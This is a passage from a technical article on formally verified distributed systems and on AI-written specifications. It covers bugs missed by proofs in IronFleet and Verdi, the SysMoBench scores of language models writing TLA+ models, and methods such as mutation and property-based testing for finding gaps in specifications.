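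- If a restarting server couldn't open its snapshot, it assumed that there wasn't one. A temporary error, such as having too many files open, could make it behave as if earlier requests had never happened.
- The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't check for them in the data that clients sent. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the team found no bugs of this kind in it.

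One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. When a replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader had to list every log entry the replica was missing. The function that built the list called itself once per entry and ran out of stack memory. Verdi's proof treats it as a mathematical function, which has no memory limit. In a real deployment, the lagging replica could crash one leader after another until the whole system was down.

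### Solvers, kernels and build tools

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, could accept any program if the SMT solver Z3 crashed. NuBuild ran Dafny, which relied on Z3, on each file and read the output. If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed a summary that counted no errors, followed by a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted even programs that asserted "false". This could easily happen because IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, and Z3 failed to start.

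An easy safeguard is to regularly give the tools a false theorem and check that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend doing this on the same machines that build the final program.

The study didn't look for errors in the reasoning of Z3 or of Rocq's kernel, so it doesn't show how common those are. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past kernel bugs that made it possible to prove false statements. An AI that tries thousands of proofs may be more likely than a person to stumble on such a bug, which is a good reason to check important AI-written proofs with a second, independent program.

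### Can AI write the model?

A kernel doesn't check whether an AI has described the right protocol. Sergey found that Claude Code handled Veil's unusual syntax well but left crucial parts out of its FloodSet models, including partial delivery.

In a model without partial delivery, even a one-round version of FloodSet would satisfy agreement, although real nodes running it could disagree after one crash. Claude also added unnecessary detail, such as a record of messages in transit. Sergey concluded that a human expert was still crucial for getting a faithful model.

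#### Eleven real systems

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability more broadly by asking AI to write TLA+ models of code from 11 real systems. They include a lock from the Asterinas operating system (213 lines of Rust), three implementations of Raft, and the largest, ZooKeeper's leader election (5,360 lines of Java). The instructions list which actions to model and which details to leave out, so people have already made some of the hardest decisions.

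The benchmark grades each model at four levels. The scores below come from a 2026 SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers and cover 11 language models:

| Level | What it tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Is the model valid TLA+? | Mostly near 100% |
| Runtime | Can the TLC model checker run it without errors? | 30–92% |
| Conformance | Does it allow the steps that the real system takes? | About 46% on average |
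| Invariants | Does it satisfy the system's safety and liveness properties? | About 41% on average; 16–81% |

Difficulty varies a lot between systems. Nearly every language model does well on the simple locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores only 25% overall on Redis's version of Raft. Scores have improved since 2025, when the best conformance score for etcd's Raft was about 15%.

Agents can do much better, as Specula's perfect score shows, though its developers also designed the benchmark.

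The most dangerous modeling errors leave out real behavior, because a safety proof then doesn't cover it. One of Claude Sonnet's mistakes with ZooKeeper was of this kind. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it moves to that round and then processes the message. Claude's model of ZooKeeper let a server process a message only if it had already reached that round, so the model never entered states that real servers pass through in every election.

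In the 2025 tests, AI-written models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties but only 8.3% of the safety properties. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of weak reasoning about time, and missing fairness assumptions were one cause. The low safety figure isn't very reassuring, since a model that does too little can easily satisfy safety properties.

#### TLAssist and Byzantine broadcast

A model of a Byzantine protocol also has to describe what faulty nodes can do. Cao and colleagues built TLAssist, a partly automatic tool for Byzantine reliable broadcast that gives a language model a fixed workflow and a structured format for describing the protocol. They tried it on five protocols and report that the resulting protocol models were better than many public ones, including some by experts.

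The strongest evidence that the model captures faulty nodes' behavior is that TLAssist helped find a flaw in (2,3,4)-Optimistic RBC, a published protocol whose paper won an award in 2025 at CCS, a leading security conference. The protocol could violate totality, the requirement that if one honest node accepts a message, all honest nodes eventually do. The model had to include enough of the faulty nodes' behavior to expose this flaw, but that doesn't show that it included all of it. The method also relies on an expert to judge whether an error is in the protocol or in the model.

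### Testing a specification before trusting it

A reachability check tests whether a model can get into states it should be able to reach. Sergey's check that FloodSet's nodes can decide is one, but it wouldn't expose the missing partial delivery, because nodes in Claude's model do decide. It would be better to try to refute the property "after the first round, all live nodes know the same values", which is false in real FloodSet but true in Claude's model.

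Sergey found the gaps in Claude's models with checks of this kind. These checks are quick and need no proof, but they reveal only the omissions that the user thinks to test for. The audit that showed that an AI-built store rejected every write has the same weakness.

#### Trying wrong answers

Property-based testing runs a program on many random inputs to see whether a property fails. Feng and Sergey use it to test the specification instead of the program. They start with inputs whose right answers they know, and check three things:

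- The specification covers the input.
- It accepts the right answer.
- It rejects every other answer.

Suppose a specification for sorting requires the result to be in ascending order and to contain every element of the input. For an empty list, it accepts the right answer, [], but also [0], because it allows extra elements.

Random wrong answers rarely reveal anything when the format is strict, so the tool mostly makes small changes to the right answer. One task was to write a number in binary between two copies of "db". Changing one character of "db0db" showed that the specification also accepts "db/db" for the number 0. This happens because the specification turns characters into digits by subtraction, and subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the result would be negative.

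The tool found 13 faulty specifications among 188 in VERINA and 18 among 104 in CLEVER. People had written and reviewed these specifications, and both benchmark teams acknowledged the faults.

The third check doesn't directly suit consensus, which can have several right answers. If nodes propose 0 and 1, they may agree on either. Feng and Sergey suggest using a looser check for such tasks. To test a specification of agreement, one could take a correct execution, change one node's decision, and check that the specification rejects the result.

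#### Breaking the code on purpose

Another way to find gaps in a specification is to break the code and see whether verification still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random parts of a Dafny program. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, taking between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function it changed. This method finds features that the code has but the specification doesn't require, so it can't find a requirement that is missing from both.

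#### Comparing the model with running code

SysMoBench's conformance test can reveal that a model describes a textbook protocol instead of the real system, but it covers only behavior recorded while the system ran. In one run, the Asterinas code never used a particular way of acquiring a lock, so the test could not check that part of the model.

Recordings also simplify the system's state. The benchmark sometimes represents a Raft log by only its length and the term of its last entry, which isn't enough to check a step that depends on an entry in the middle.

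The test also doesn't detect a model that allows too much, because a model in which anything can happen would allow every recorded step. The separate test of invariants is therefore necessary.

#### Reading only the statements

When Claude formalized a cryptography paper for Succinct, reviewers read only the Lean statements and compared them with the English originals. Succinct found this much easier than checking the paper's arguments by hand, although people can still have to review a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol.

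Human review is the most direct way to check whether a specification matches what people want, but reviewers miss things. Fonseca and colleagues didn't notice at first that IronFleet's specification, though short, allowed repeated requests.

Reviewers have to read the protocol model as well as the theorem about it. The formula for agreement would look the same in a correct model of FloodSet as in one that wrongly omits partial delivery, because the mistake is in the action that delivers messages.
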